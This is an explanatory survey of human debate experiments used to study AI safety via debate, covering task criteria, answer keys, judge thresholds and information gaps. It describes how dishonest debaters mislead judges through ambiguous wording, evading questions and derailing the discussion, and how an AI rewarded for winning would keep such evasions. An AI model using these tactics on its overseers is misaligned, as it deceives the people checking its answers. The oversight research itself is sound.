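# Choosing tasks and judges for human debate experiments that stand in for AI debate

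## What human debate experiments stand in for

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate as a way to train and supervise AI systems whose answers people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a human judge decides which one wins. A developer who cannot tell whether an answer is right may still be able to tell which side argued better, and can reward the systems on that basis.

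Whether AI debate works depends partly on the AI systems and partly on the people who judge them. Researchers use human debate experiments to study the judges. They replace the AI systems with human debaters, choose questions whose answers they already know, and record how often the judge picks the right answer.

### The debate game

In the simplest version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner, following an instruction such as "choose the debater who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so each debater tries to maximize its own chance of winning. After training, the developer can skip the debate because only the opening answers are needed.

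Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on vacation. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans that way, until the first debater points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters don't need to list every consideration for and against the two places, because a skilled debater with a stronger objection would have raised it. The one line of argument that the judge sees is therefore evidence about all the lines that the debaters left out. For the same reason, refuting a single claim should be enough to win, whereas in competitive debating a speaker loses credit for every argument they leave unanswered.

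All this rests on Irving and colleagues' central claim that in the debate game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They support the claim theoretically with complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require. If the judge is an algorithm that can make only quick checks (technically, one that runs in polynomial time), then checking answers directly covers the class of problems called NP. With optimal debaters, the same judge can settle anything in PSPACE, a class that includes, for example, perfect play in any competitive game of reasonable length.

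Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can check a claim that it could not check alone. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below some enormous number. The judge has no time to count them, so Alice must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of these two counts is false too, and Bob points to a false one. Alice splits that half again, and they continue until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge tests. A range of a million numbers takes about twenty such steps. If Alice's total is true, she can give true counts at every step, leaving Bob no false count to point to.

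Because human judges are not algorithms and few questions split cleanly into parts, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) states as a hypothesis that optimal play in the debate game results in true, useful answers. "Optimal" here means most convincing to a human. The debaters are rewarded only for winning the judge's verdict, so they have no other motive to be truthful. The hypothesis is therefore largely a claim that people will find the true answer most convincing when both sides argue as well as possible.

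### Why people took the debaters' place

In 2018 and 2019 no AI system could hold such a debate in ordinary language. Irving and colleagues ran their experiment on images of handwritten digits, with a small image classifier as the judge. Two programs took turns revealing pixels, one to support the correct digit and the other to support a wrong one. With six pixels revealed, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% on randomly chosen pixels to 88.9% under debate. This is a respectable result about game-playing programs, but the experiment had no human judge and no argument in words.

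Irving and Askell suspected that the difficulties with human judges might show up only in realistic settings, such as discussions of value-laden questions in natural language. They did not want research on the human side of debate to wait until AI systems could hold such discussions, so they proposed replacing both AI debaters with people. The idea adapts the "Wizard of Oz" study from human-computer interaction research, in which a hidden person plays the part of a computer, although here the participants would know about the substitution. The result is a social science experiment that needs no machine learning.

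A human debate experiment has a task and a judge. The task is the set of questions under debate and any information the debaters and the judge receive. The experimenter asks, "For a given task and judge, is the winning debate strategy honest?"

In the original game, debaters choose their own answers, and both may choose the same one. In the experiments, the experimenter instead assigns the correct answer to one debater, called honest, and an incorrect answer to the other, called dishonest. Irving and colleagues explained that somebody has to be made to lie because people may be inclined to tell the truth in a way that an AI system would not. If the honest debater beats every liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a system trained to play optimally would end up honest.

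"Every liar" is a demanding condition because it includes skilled liars, which is why the question uses the word "winning". Suppose an experimenter recruits debaters at random and finds that judges side with the honest one nine times in ten. Lies may be hard to defend to these judges, or the liars may have been beginners who would have learned which evasions a judge lets pass after fifty more debates. The result is consistent with both explanations. The difference matters for AI debate because an AI system rewarded for winning would keep whatever evasions worked.

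Irving and Askell suggest training the debaters, letting them practice against each other and selecting those who win most often. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) did some of this in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They recruited members of a university debate team, ranked participants on leaderboards for each role, and revealed the correct answer after every debate so that people could learn from their mistakes. Steps like these reduce the doubt but don't remove it, since somebody may still find a better lie. They also make experiments expensive, because a new task may require new or retrained debaters before anyone can measure the judges.

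Human debate experiments can give stronger evidence against debate than for it. If competent honest debaters keep losing to liars, the method has failed for that task and judge, and better liars would be unlikely to change that. If the honest debaters keep winning, the liars may just have been bad at lying. People can lie badly because they lack practice or are reluctant to do it, and experts in a subject have often spent their careers practicing only the honest side. Irving and Askell's primary worry is that an experiment will appear to succeed where the method would in fact fail.

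### Nine criteria for a task

To make an all-human experiment informative about AI debate, Irving and Askell listed nine things to look for in a task:

1. The experimenter knows the correct answer from some source other than the debate.
2. The false answer is plausible, and the judge does not know the truth at the outset.
3. The debaters know more than the judge.
4. A full argument for the correct answer would take longer than the debate allows.
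5. The judge can check at least some facts.
6. The debaters give off no "tells", which are signs of lying, such as a slow reply, that a human shows and an AI system might not.
7. There are enough questions, judges and debaters to reach statistically significant results.
8. Optionally, the task involves a known bias, so that the experiment shows whether debate reduces it or makes it worse.
9. Ideally, the questions resemble those that people will want AI systems to answer, in science, mathematics or ethics for instance.

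Much of the list guards against uninformative wins by the honest debater, such as those that happen because the lie was absurd, a complete proof fit into the opening statement, or the liar hesitated. Other items rule out experiments where debate would be pointless. If the debaters know no more than the judge, the experimenter might as well ask the judge directly. Argument also won't help if the judge can check nothing, as when two people argue over a coin toss that only they saw.

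The criteria conflict, as Irving and Askell acknowledge. A question must be easy enough to have a known answer but hard enough to have a plausible false one. Realism is difficult to combine with nearly every other criterion. Realistic questions about physics or law call for expert debaters, whose scarcity limits the amount of data and who may be unable to build a coherent misleading story. Questions that touch on ethical bias tend to be ones on which people disagree, so the experimenter lacks a reliable, independent answer key for scoring the verdicts.

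Artificial tasks have different drawbacks. Irving and colleagues built a website on which two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel to the judge. The questions never run out, the answer is certain and the judge knows nothing about the photograph beforehand. But the game doesn't resemble any question that people need an AI system to answer. A judge can also spoil the game by giving each debater fifteen seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible, because the honest player can describe what is there while the liar has to make details up quickly.

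Irving and Askell propose starting with synthetic tasks, moving toward realistic ones over time, and running many experiments that each meet some of the criteria. They concede that this takes longer and could miss interactions between the criteria. For instance, a judge might resist a bias in a simple task and handle difficult material well in a neutral one, but still fail at a difficult task that triggers the bias.

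### Strong judges, weak judges and a threshold

Even a perfectly designed task leaves open how good the judge has to be. Irving and Askell think of debate as amplifying a judge's strengths and weaknesses. Strong judges can follow arguments they could never have produced, and test them for consistency with each other and with the few facts they can check. They may begin with a bias but drop it once a debater exposes it. A weak judge who welcomes evidence for what they already believe, and won't listen to an explanation of why it misleads, rewards the debater who supplies more of it. The best strategy for persuading that judge may be quite malicious.

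If this picture is right, debate works for judges above some threshold of ability and fails for those below it. In their 2018 proposal, Irving and colleagues similarly inferred from the complexity argument that, beyond a certain level of judging ability, only the debaters' capacity limits what debate can do. They did not know whether people reach that level. One obstacle they considered was belief bias, the tendency to assess an argument by whether its conclusion fits one's prior beliefs instead of by its logic.

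Irving and Askell describe the threshold model as "only intuition" and give two ways it could fail. The region between clear success and clear failure could be so wide that the word "threshold" would mean little. Or the threshold could vary so much between questions that even quite strong judges would fall below it on many of them. The second possibility is the bigger problem for experimenters, because judges who do well on questions about short stories might do badly on questions about chemistry. Irving and Askell include whether judging ability carries over between domains in their list of questions to investigate.

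The conjecture suggests that more skillful debaters should raise judge accuracy, the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer, if the judges are above the threshold, and lower it if they are below. An experiment with debaters at only one skill level therefore provides little evidence about which side of the threshold its judges are on. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still counts the human judge among the limitations of debate, and a more serious one as the gap in ability between people and the most advanced models widens.

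### Sandwiching, and what to compare debate with

Human debate experiments are closely related to sandwiching, a design Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 for studying how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) describes it in detail. The experimenter picks a task on which an AI model is more capable than a typical person but less capable than an expert. Non-experts try to get reliable performance out of the model without the experts' help. The experts check the result only once the non-experts are satisfied with it. The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a superhuman system, except that the experts can catch their mistakes.

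Bowman and colleagues simplified the design for their own experiment. They replaced the experts with multiple-choice questions that already had answer keys, and participants could chat with the model but not retrain it. Participants scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. In each of the two groups of five, the researchers excluded one person who did very well without help (84% against 57% for the others on exam questions), because the design is meant for non-experts who lack something the model can supply.

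A human debate experiment has the same layers: the judge is the non-expert, the debaters take the place of the model, and the answer key replaces the experts' checks. Michael and colleagues present their study as a variant of sandwiching in this sense. Debate also suits this design because it guarantees misbehavior. A debater with the wrong answer has every reason to mislead, so the judge faces a hard case even when the debaters, human or AI, would normally be helpful.

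To tell whether a debate has helped, the experimenter needs a comparison, and two are in common use:

- In direct answering, the judge sees the question and the possible answers and chooses with no help from debaters. The resulting accuracy shows what the judge already knew or could guess.
- In consultancy, a single expert argues for one answer, which is correct half of the time, and the judge may ask questions before deciding. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a worst-case version of training an AI system on human approval, in which people cannot tell true answers from answers that merely sound true.

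The choice between the two baselines matters because debate can beat one and not the other. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) call consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant is wrong half the time.

### After the language barrier

The 2019 reason for using human debaters no longer holds, because AI systems can now argue in natural language. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), human judges assessed debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. It is also no longer obvious that people argue better than AI systems. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found AI systems more persuasive than elite competitive debaters in one-to-one text conversations, though not in two-sided debates.

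Replacing human debaters with AI models makes it easier to produce many debates and prevents human hesitation from revealing who is arguing for the false answer. Experimenters still have to find questions with a known answer and a believable false one, decide what the judge may see and check, and test whether the judge is good enough. AI debaters may also be reluctant to argue for a false answer. Carro and colleagues had to require theirs to keep to a line of reasoning that matched the assigned side, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise have drifted toward the same position.

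## Questions with a known answer that judges can still get wrong

The first two criteria in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, a known correct answer and a plausible false one, conflict. What makes an answer key trustworthy, such as wide agreement or a short proof, also makes the correct answer easy to recognize. When experts disagree about a question, the false answer is more believable, but it is also less certain that the key is right.

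Developers want to use debate on questions that have no other source of truth, because if they had one, they could train a system on it directly. Experimenters instead have to use questions that they can answer and the judge cannot, usually because they have spent more time on the problem or have read something the judge hasn't.

### Six properties of a debate question

A team at OpenAI spent the second half of 2019 looking for such questions and testing debate rules on them. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) says the team wanted judges to identify the correct answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes with the debate. The team tried questions about a text that only the debaters could read, but settled on puzzles from L. C. Epstein's book *Thinking Physics*. These short problems, on topics from mechanics to relativity, take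 careful thought but little calculation. The team chose them partly because they involve concepts that are unfamiliar and confusing to the judge, which debate will eventually have to handle.

The team wanted six things from a question:

1. Smart, attentive judges often get it wrong, while the debaters reliably get it right. Otherwise nobody could tell whether the debate had helped.
2. The experimenters understand the problem fairly well, so they can follow which claims are false and how the parts of each argument support one another.
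3. No simple knock-down argument settles it. Some hard questions need only a single insight, and the team was more interested in those that require several strands of reasoning.
4. It needs little formal mathematics. The team was fairly confident that debate works there and wanted to study fuzzier reasoning.
5. The debaters know the answer because they understand the problem, and not merely because they have seen what happens.
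6. To anyone who understands the problem, there is clearly one right answer.

The first two conflict somewhat, because a problem that confuses smart judges may confuse the experimenters too. But unlike the judges, the experimenters can read the answer, discuss it and study the subject beforehand.

Simple gambles show why the third property matters. Suppose the question is whether to take $2 for certain or a gamble that pays $1 with 40% probability and $3 otherwise. The honest debater can calculate that the gamble pays $2.20 on average, which leaves the dishonest debater with little to argue. Irving and Askell raise this concern about using gambles in debate experiments.

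The team added the fifth property after trouble with a question about slinkies, coiled-spring toys that behave in counterintuitive ways. Videos left no doubt about the correct answer, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a convincing explanation of why it was correct. An honest debater in that position can only report having seen the result, while a dishonest one can offer a theory. Barnes and colleagues neither expect nor require debate to work on questions like this.

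A debater may also understand a question well enough to know the answer but not well enough to find the flaw in a wrong argument. In one debate about two pipes that squirt water, Barnes played both sides. She was confident that, without friction, the water had to squirt equally far from both pipes, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest argument used the Bernoulli principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to conclude that one pipe had higher pressure and would squirt farther. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but she could not find the flaw. A judge might still have preferred the perpetual motion argument because it was simpler. The team did not want to depend on that, since weighing two large arguments is unlikely to work in subjects the judge doesn't understand. They wanted the honest debater to be able to point to one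 small false claim.

As for the sixth property, several promising questions were underspecified. The team noticed this only when they constructed the dishonest arguments and found a fairly reasonable case for the "wrong" answer. If they had run the debates, they would have counted every judge who accepted that case as deceived, and debate would have looked worse than it is. Writing the best dishonest argument in advance is therefore an easy way to check the answer key. The team hoped to fix most of these questions by changing details of the setup.

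### An ice cube with an air bubble

One of the team's favorite questions is about an ice cube with a large air bubble inside, floating in water. When the ice melts, does the water level go down, stay the same or rise?

Ice without a bubble is the easier case. The University of Illinois' *Ice Cube Floating in a Glass of Water* (2007) gives the standard explanation that floating ice displaces its own weight in water, so the meltwater fills exactly the volume the ice had displaced and the water level stays the same.

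*Thinking Physics* has a version with icebergs in bathtubs, summarized by the Physics Forums user neorich. The book's argument about the bubble is that moving it to the top of the iceberg wouldn't change the iceberg's weight, so the iceberg would displace the same amount of water. Popping the bubble wouldn't change the weight either, and would leave an ordinary iceberg, so the water level stays the same when the ice melts. The level also stays the same if the iceberg contains a pocket of unfrozen water, but it falls if the iceberg contains a railway spike. The spike displaces its own weight in water while the ice carries it, but only its own volume once it is on the bottom of the tub. A judge who half remembers that things trapped in ice can matter will find a wrong answer about the bubble believable.

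Although this answer key seems firm, neorich argues against it. Air has weight, so the trapped air must displace a little water, and the level should fall slightly when the ice melts and the air escapes. This argument is incomplete, because the surrounding air also holds the iceberg up a little. If the trapped air is as dense as the air outside, the bubble's weight and the extra lift from its volume cancel out. Temperature also affects the level. According to the University of Illinois answer, melting ice cools the water, which makes it shrink slightly, except between 0 and 4 °C, where cooling makes it expand.

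So "stays the same" is the right answer for an idealized tub. A debater assigned "goes down" could persuade a careful judge with true statements about effects too small to see. An experimenter can prevent this by telling everyone to ignore the weight of air and changes in temperature, but must first notice that the question needs this instruction.

### "The iceberg's displacement"

Even when a question is worded precisely, debaters can use imprecise words to argue about it. In one of the physics debates, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over the edge.

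Suppose the ice weighs 90 grams, so the iceberg displaces 90 cubic centimeters of water, and the bubble takes up 20 cubic centimeters, all below the waterline. The submerged part of the iceberg is then 70 cubic centimeters of ice and 20 of air. When the air escapes and water fills the hole, the iceberg sinks until 90 cubic centimeters of ice are under water. The ice then displaces as much water as the iceberg did before, so the water level stays the same.

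If "the iceberg" means the ice together with its air, it displaced 90 before and still does, so the claim that displacement increased is false. If "the iceberg" means the ice alone, the volume under water rose from 70 to 90, but no water spills, because the ice only moved into space the air had occupied. Neither reading supports the whole argument, but a dishonest debater can adopt the second when the opponent challenges the increase and the first when the opponent challenges the spill. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone advances a strong claim and retreats to a weaker one under attack.

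The honest debater can try to explain the switch, but in practice this did not work reliably. The explanation is long and hard to follow, and the team's rules allowed only 250 characters for an argument. The judge also can't simply rule against whoever speaks ambiguously, because honest debaters inevitably do so too. The team found still more meanings in the phrase, depending on whether displacement refers to volume or weight, and to water or air. They expected the problem to get much worse with concepts less familiar than volume.

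Their remedy was cross-examination. The honest debater questions a copy of the opponent as it was when it made the claim, before either side knew which part would be attacked. For example, the honest debater can ask whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers ice and air or ice alone. If the copy answers "ice alone", the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it answers "ice and air", the honest debater points out that the air escapes instead of sinking lower. If it refuses to answer, the honest debater can show the judge the refusal. Because nobody can copy a human debater, the team designed substitutes. In one, the players return to an earlier round and replay the debate whenever an answer seems to have changed. In another, which the team had not tested, each debater has a partner who waits outside and later answers the same question without knowing how the debate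 went. The team thought cross-examination looked promising in several practical examples.

Experimenters should fix or discard an underspecified question because its answer key is unreliable. If the question is clear but the debaters use ambiguous terms, the answer key is still valid. There is good reason to keep such a question, since the ambiguity exposes a weakness that an AI debater could exploit.

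### The easiest question that should work but doesn't

Barnes and colleagues were looking for "the easiest thing that should work but doesn't", and floating ice fits that description well. A judge can learn everything relevant in a few minutes, and the debaters understood the topic thoroughly, so when the honest side still loses, the rules of the debate are probably at fault. A wrong verdict in a debate about quantum field theory is harder to explain, because the judge may have lacked the mathematics, the honest debater may have been confused, or the answer key may have been wrong. The honest side did lose in the team's early, loosely structured debates, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them and steered the discussion away from the weak points.

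This rule is sensible for finding faults, but it makes the results a poor estimate of how often debate works, because keeping the questions on which debate fails gives a lower judge accuracy than a random selection would. The team planned to deal with the failures first. Once debates worked reliably, they would try to break them with harder questions, more debates and a bounty for anyone who found a winning dishonest strategy.

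### Where to find hard questions with firm keys

Textbook puzzles come with a published answer and an explanation, which help both experimenters and debaters. Textbooks often include a puzzle because people's intuitions about it are wrong. Suitable puzzles are scarce, though, because each one needs checking for hidden assumptions like those about the ice cube. The OpenAI team ended up with only a few that it was particularly happy with. A judge may also have seen a well-known puzzle before.

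Paid readers can produce questions in much larger numbers. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), in *QuALITY*, built a set of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about stories and articles of up to 6,000 words. They hired 22 writers, most of them with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching, to read each text in full and write questions with four possible answers. Two groups of readers then tested every question:

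- Five readers worked against the clock. They saw the question and the options first, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more to choose.
- Three or five readers had no time limit. They read the whole text, answered, and said whether one option was clearly the most correct.

The correct answer to each question is the one chosen by a majority of the group made up of its writer and untimed readers. Pang and colleagues discarded any question that lacked a majority answer or that most untimed readers considered ambiguous or unanswerable, which removed about 12% of them. The 3,360 questions that most timed readers got wrong, almost exactly half the total, form a subset called QuALITY-HARD. Writers earned a bonus for each question in this subset. The process cost $9.10 per question.

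The method measures both criteria. Failure under time pressure shows that people can get the question wrong, and agreement among unhurried readers supports the key. The criteria still conflict, though, because selecting for difficulty seems to bring in a few more flawed questions. Individual readers judged 92.8% of the hard questions answerable and unambiguous, against 95.1% of the easy ones. When new readers answered a sample without a time limit, their majority answer matched the key on 89.1% of the hard questions and 97.0% of the easy ones. Any errors in the key limit the accuracy that judges can reach.

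A question that is hard for a reader in a hurry may still be easy to judge in a debate. The timed readers may have failed only because they didn't find the right paragraph, which an honest debater can quote in the opening statement. For their debates at New York University, Michael and colleagues therefore kept only hard questions that the untimed readers thought needed more than a sentence or two of context.

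A debate needs only one of the three wrong options. Pang and colleagues had asked the untimed readers to pick the best "distractor", meaning the most tempting wrong answer, and Michael and colleagues used the one that readers picked most often. The readers agreed only weakly, with a median agreement of 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) selected wrong options in two ways. Some had worked well as distractors for timed readers, and others were named as distractors by untimed readers. People were slightly less accurate when the wrong option came from the untimed readers. This difference was no larger when they also read written arguments for the options, so the untimed readers' choices were probably no easier to argue for. Debate experiments need wrong answers that hold up under argument,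 and an answer can be tempting at first sight but still hard to defend.

### Letting models disagree by themselves

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (July 2026) used wrong answers that models had reached themselves, rather than assigning them. It used two pairs of expert models, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The questions came from three expert-level test sets, including GPQA, which covers graduate biology, physics and chemistry. The models in each pair answered separately and explained their reasoning. The researchers kept only the questions on which the two models disagreed and one was right, leaving 620 cases.

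The filter finds hard questions, and the weaker models that served as judges got between 11% and 26% right without help. The answer keys are less certain, because two strong models may disagree about an exam question when the question is ambiguous or the official answer is wrong, as well as when one of them has made a mistake. The researchers acknowledge that natural disagreements make it harder to guarantee a well-defined correct answer.

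When models disagree naturally, a debater's identity is also a clue to the correct answer. In each pair, one model was right much more often than the other, so a judge who always sided with the better model would have scored 64.6% on average, more than judges achieved with debate (49.2%) or with the collaborative method that the researchers proposed (62.1%). If judges can tell the models apart by their style, they may learn which one to trust without assessing the arguments. Recognizing the debater doesn't help when the experimenter randomly chooses which debater defends the correct answer.

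### What each kind of wrong answer says about future errors

Assigning a debater a wrong answer lets the experimenter study deliberate deception. The dishonest debater knows or suspects that the answer is false and looks for the best defense of it. An AI system rewarded only for winning might do the same. But the false answers in QuALITY came from writers who earned a bonus for fooling people who were in a hurry, and nothing suggests that an AI system would make those particular mistakes. Such an experiment can show whether judges resist a well-defended falsehood, but it provides little evidence about which falsehoods judges of AI debates will face or how often.

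Unprompted errors are mistakes that models actually made, and the arguments for them start from the reasoning that produced them. Those arguments may be more coherent than ones made up on request, and the errors may be more like those an overseer will meet in everyday use. But they include no intentional lies, and they exclude every question on which both models gave the same wrong answer. Those shared errors could be the most troublesome for AI debate, particularly between two copies of one system, because neither debater would object. The set of questions also goes out of date, since a stronger model may answer correctly what GPT-4o got wrong and make new mistakes elsewhere.

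An experimenter could combine the approaches by collecting wrong answers that models gave without being asked to, having experts confirm the correct answers, and then randomly assigning the correct and incorrect answers to debaters. The 2026 paper suggests testing its method with assigned positions, which would let the experimenters control which answer is correct.

### Too easy to need debate, too hard to begin

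Task difficulty also matters when debate is used to train AI systems. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that debate has an advantage over ordinary training on human ratings only when the space of possible outputs is large and complex. In its example, a lawyer would need a very long time to check a contract of several thousand pages, but could quickly judge a few lines that a second AI system has singled out as flawed. On a simpler task, people can rate the output directly, so debate has no advantage.

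If the task is too complex for current systems, training "never gets off the ground". Debaters learn from the judge's verdicts, and these carry hardly any information about who was right if neither side can find the flaw in the other's argument. Barnes and colleagues had a related concern that a judge might prefer complete honesty to dishonesty but fail to reward a debater for becoming somewhat less dishonest. A system that starts out bad would then have no gradual path to improvement.

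Human debaters don't need to learn their subject from the judge's verdicts, so experiments with people can use questions on which AI training would stall. The questions can only be as hard as the debaters can understand, as the slinky question showed. A task that suits human debaters may therefore be a poor choice for AI training, and the range of difficulty that suits training rises as AI systems improve.

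### Questions of value

Many of the questions people will want AI advice on are partly about values, and these have no complete answer key. Irving and Askell define the right answer as the one a person would give after shedding their biases, learning all the relevant facts and thinking for as long as they liked, a state that philosophers call reflective equilibrium. They expect some disagreements between people and between cultures to remain even then.

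Agreement can serve as an approximate answer key. For debates between experts, Irving and Askell suggest questions on which the two debaters or their wider field already agree, and they list ethics as a possible field. The QuALITY answer key also rests on agreement, but its readers could settle their differences by checking a text. Agreement among ethicists is weaker evidence that an answer is correct, and limiting an experiment to questions on which they agree leaves out the contested ones, where help would be most valuable.

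For some questions, the right answer depends on a particular community. In a trust game, an investor hands money to a trustee, who decides how much to return. Irving and Askell propose finding the correct amount by asking earlier players how much the trustee *should* return, not how much most trustees do return. This gives a definite answer key, but it may not apply in other communities.

Sometimes the experimenter knows only part of the answer. Nobody may know whether a particular job applicant deserves a callback, but most people would agree that the decision shouldn't depend on whether the name on the résumé sounds white or African American. An experimenter can run the same debate under two names and count how often the verdict changes. This catches only one kind of error, since a judge who turns down every applicant would pass.

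The best answer to some questions may also be that informed people disagree. Irving and Askell would consider an AI system aligned if it recognized such a disagreement and either chose an action that was reasonable on every view or left the matter to further human deliberation. A debate that one of two opposing answers must win doesn't allow that response, so the experimenter would have to allow ties or assign one debater to argue that the question is unsettled.

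## What debaters know and the judge does not

An experimenter who has a question with a firm answer key also needs debaters with some advantage over the judge in answering it. The advantage gives the honest debater something useful to tell the judge. It also gives the dishonest debater a chance to mislead, because a judge who could answer the question alone would ignore the lie. A debate experiment tests which effect is larger.

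The debaters' advantage over the judge can be an information gap, where they have seen something the judge hasn't, or a capability gap, where everyone sees the same material but the debaters reason better or know the field better. Experimenters have created these gaps by hiding a text or image from the judge, having experts debate before a layperson, pairing strong AI debaters with a weaker judge, and giving only the debaters a tool.

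### Hiding a text or an image

In some experiments, the debaters read a document or look at a picture, and the judge sees only the parts they reveal. The game with the hidden photograph and the reading debates at New York University both work this way. The experimenter knows exactly what the judge is missing. Debaters are easy to find, since anyone who has read the document can argue about it. The experimenter can also show some judges the whole source and compare their accuracy with that of judges who saw a debate.

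Hiding a text from the judge imitates an AI system that has read more than its overseer has time to read. This setup leaves out any difference in understanding, because a judge who sees the right passage from a short story can usually follow it as well as the debaters can.

Hiding the text from the judge also makes direct answering an easy baseline to beat. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, point out that a judge who answers a reading question alone has seen less of the text than a judge who has read a debate about it. Even quotations picked at random might help the judge a little. When debate beats direct answering in such an experiment, part of the gain may therefore come from the extra text rather than the argument.

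### Pairing experts with a layperson

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* proposes that two experts debate a question from their field in front of a judge who doesn't know the subject. The field could be science or law, but also a hobby, local customs or cricket, which makes experts easier to recruit. The experimenter decides what the judge may look up. In a physics debate, for instance, the experimenter might let the debaters quote a paragraph from Wikipedia.

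Irving and Askell tried a few such debates informally, on theoretical computer science. One was about whether PP and BPP, two classes of computational problems, are probably equal. The judge, a layperson, misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. The honest debater could easily have corrected the mistake, but didn't know what the judge was thinking. In the next debate, the judge could ask questions throughout. A debate about a short story is unlikely to go wrong in this way, because the judge at least knows what the two sides disagree about.

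Experts know much more about their subject than lay judges do, but the experimenter has less control over this gap. Laypeople may differ widely in how much physics they remember, and the experimenter can't remove the gap for a control group, as they could by giving judges a story that only the debaters had read. Experts are expensive and may be poor liars. The gap is also limited to what people already know. Physicists learned their subject from textbooks and lectures designed to teach it, and they can reuse those explanations in a debate. A superhuman system might reach its conclusions by reasoning that nobody has yet found a way to teach.

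Having debaters study a problem beforehand is easier than recruiting experts. In OpenAI's physics debates, the debaters had studied the puzzle and its solution, while the judge had about ten minutes. This works only for problems that an intelligent person can master in a few days, so the knowledge gap between debaters and judge is small.

### Setting a strong model against a weaker judge

AI debaters can face a human judge or a weaker AI model. With a model judge, researchers can run thousands of debates and change the gap between debaters and judge by substituting another model. Carro and colleagues used both human and model judges in their study of technology topics, and chose the debaters and model judges by their results on general benchmarks. They argue that this method captures more of what makes a system capable, including its persuasiveness, than hiding a text from the judge does.

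A debater model that is better than the judge model on average may not be better at the questions under debate. The judge model may also have learned the answers in training. When Carro and colleagues gave their model judges no false beliefs to start from, the judges were right about 80% of the time before any debate, which left little room for debate to help. More fundamentally, a weak model may miss an arithmetic slip that a person would notice, or know a fact that few people know, so its verdicts are indirect evidence about human judges.

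### Giving only the debaters a tool

In debates on grade-school mathematics problems, Sudhir and colleagues gave some debaters a calculator but did not give the judge one. Because the same model can debate with or without the calculator, an experimenter can attribute any difference in the debates to the tool. Debate gave the truth a larger advantage over falsehood than the other methods they tried, but the experiment was a small demonstration with 100 questions and one judge model, GPT-4o mini. Its main findings compare oversight methods and do not isolate the calculator's effect.

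Giving debaters tools, such as a calculator, imitates an AI system's ability to run code or search a database during an argument. In practice, this is close to an information gap, because the debater has a number that the judge lacks but could get with the same calculator. It becomes a capability gap only if the judge wouldn't know what to calculate or what the output means.

### Whether reading the source would be enough

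The main dispute about these designs is whether results from an information gap carry over to AI debate. Kenton and colleagues objected in 2024 that hiding a text from the judge creates only an artificial limitation. They expect superhuman systems to also differ from people in mathematical and logical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge. Someone overseeing such a system might have every document and still be unable to follow its reasoning.

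A reasonable defense of hidden texts is that lack of time to read is a real problem for overseers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) list summaries of long documents and of coding agents' work among the tasks that have no answer key and where debate is most needed. An overseer who read everything to check such a summary would have little need for it.

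Much depends on whether debaters can pass their advantage to the judge in small pieces. When the advantage is access to a hidden story, they can do this almost perfectly by quoting it. They can't quote reasoning ability, but a long argument may still break down into steps that the judge can check, as in the prime-counting example. Experimenters who use a hidden story assume that the judge will understand the decisive piece once they see it, but in experiments with a capability gap, whether the judge will understand it is the main thing to find out.

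The two designs therefore support different conclusions. If judges do well with a hidden text, this shows that they can weigh evidence selected by two partisan readers, but they may still be unable to follow an argument beyond their own abilities. If they do badly, the problem for debate is more serious, because a hidden text is easier for a judge to handle than a gap in ability.

### Nine tasks, with and without a hidden text

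Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study compared the two kinds of gap directly. It used nine tasks, each with 128 questions that had two possible answers.

In three of the nine tasks, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not: QuALITY; BoolQ, a set of questions on shorter articles; and a version of the graduate-level science test GPQA in which the debaters had a text explaining the answer. In five others, the judge could see everything the debaters could: GPQA without the text, college-level questions on many subjects, questions designed to catch untruthful models, artificial logic puzzles, and a mathematics and coding task. The ninth used college-level questions about images, which the judge could also see.

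Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself and three weaker models: Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B, the weakest. On the tasks that hid an article from the judges, every judge except Gemma 7B was more accurate with debate than when answering directly. All four did best when they read the article themselves.

The results for the five tasks that hid nothing depended on the judge:

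- Gemma 7B was more accurate without the debate.
- GPT-3.5 was more accurate with it (p = 0.037).
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no statistically significant difference.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself, was less accurate with it.

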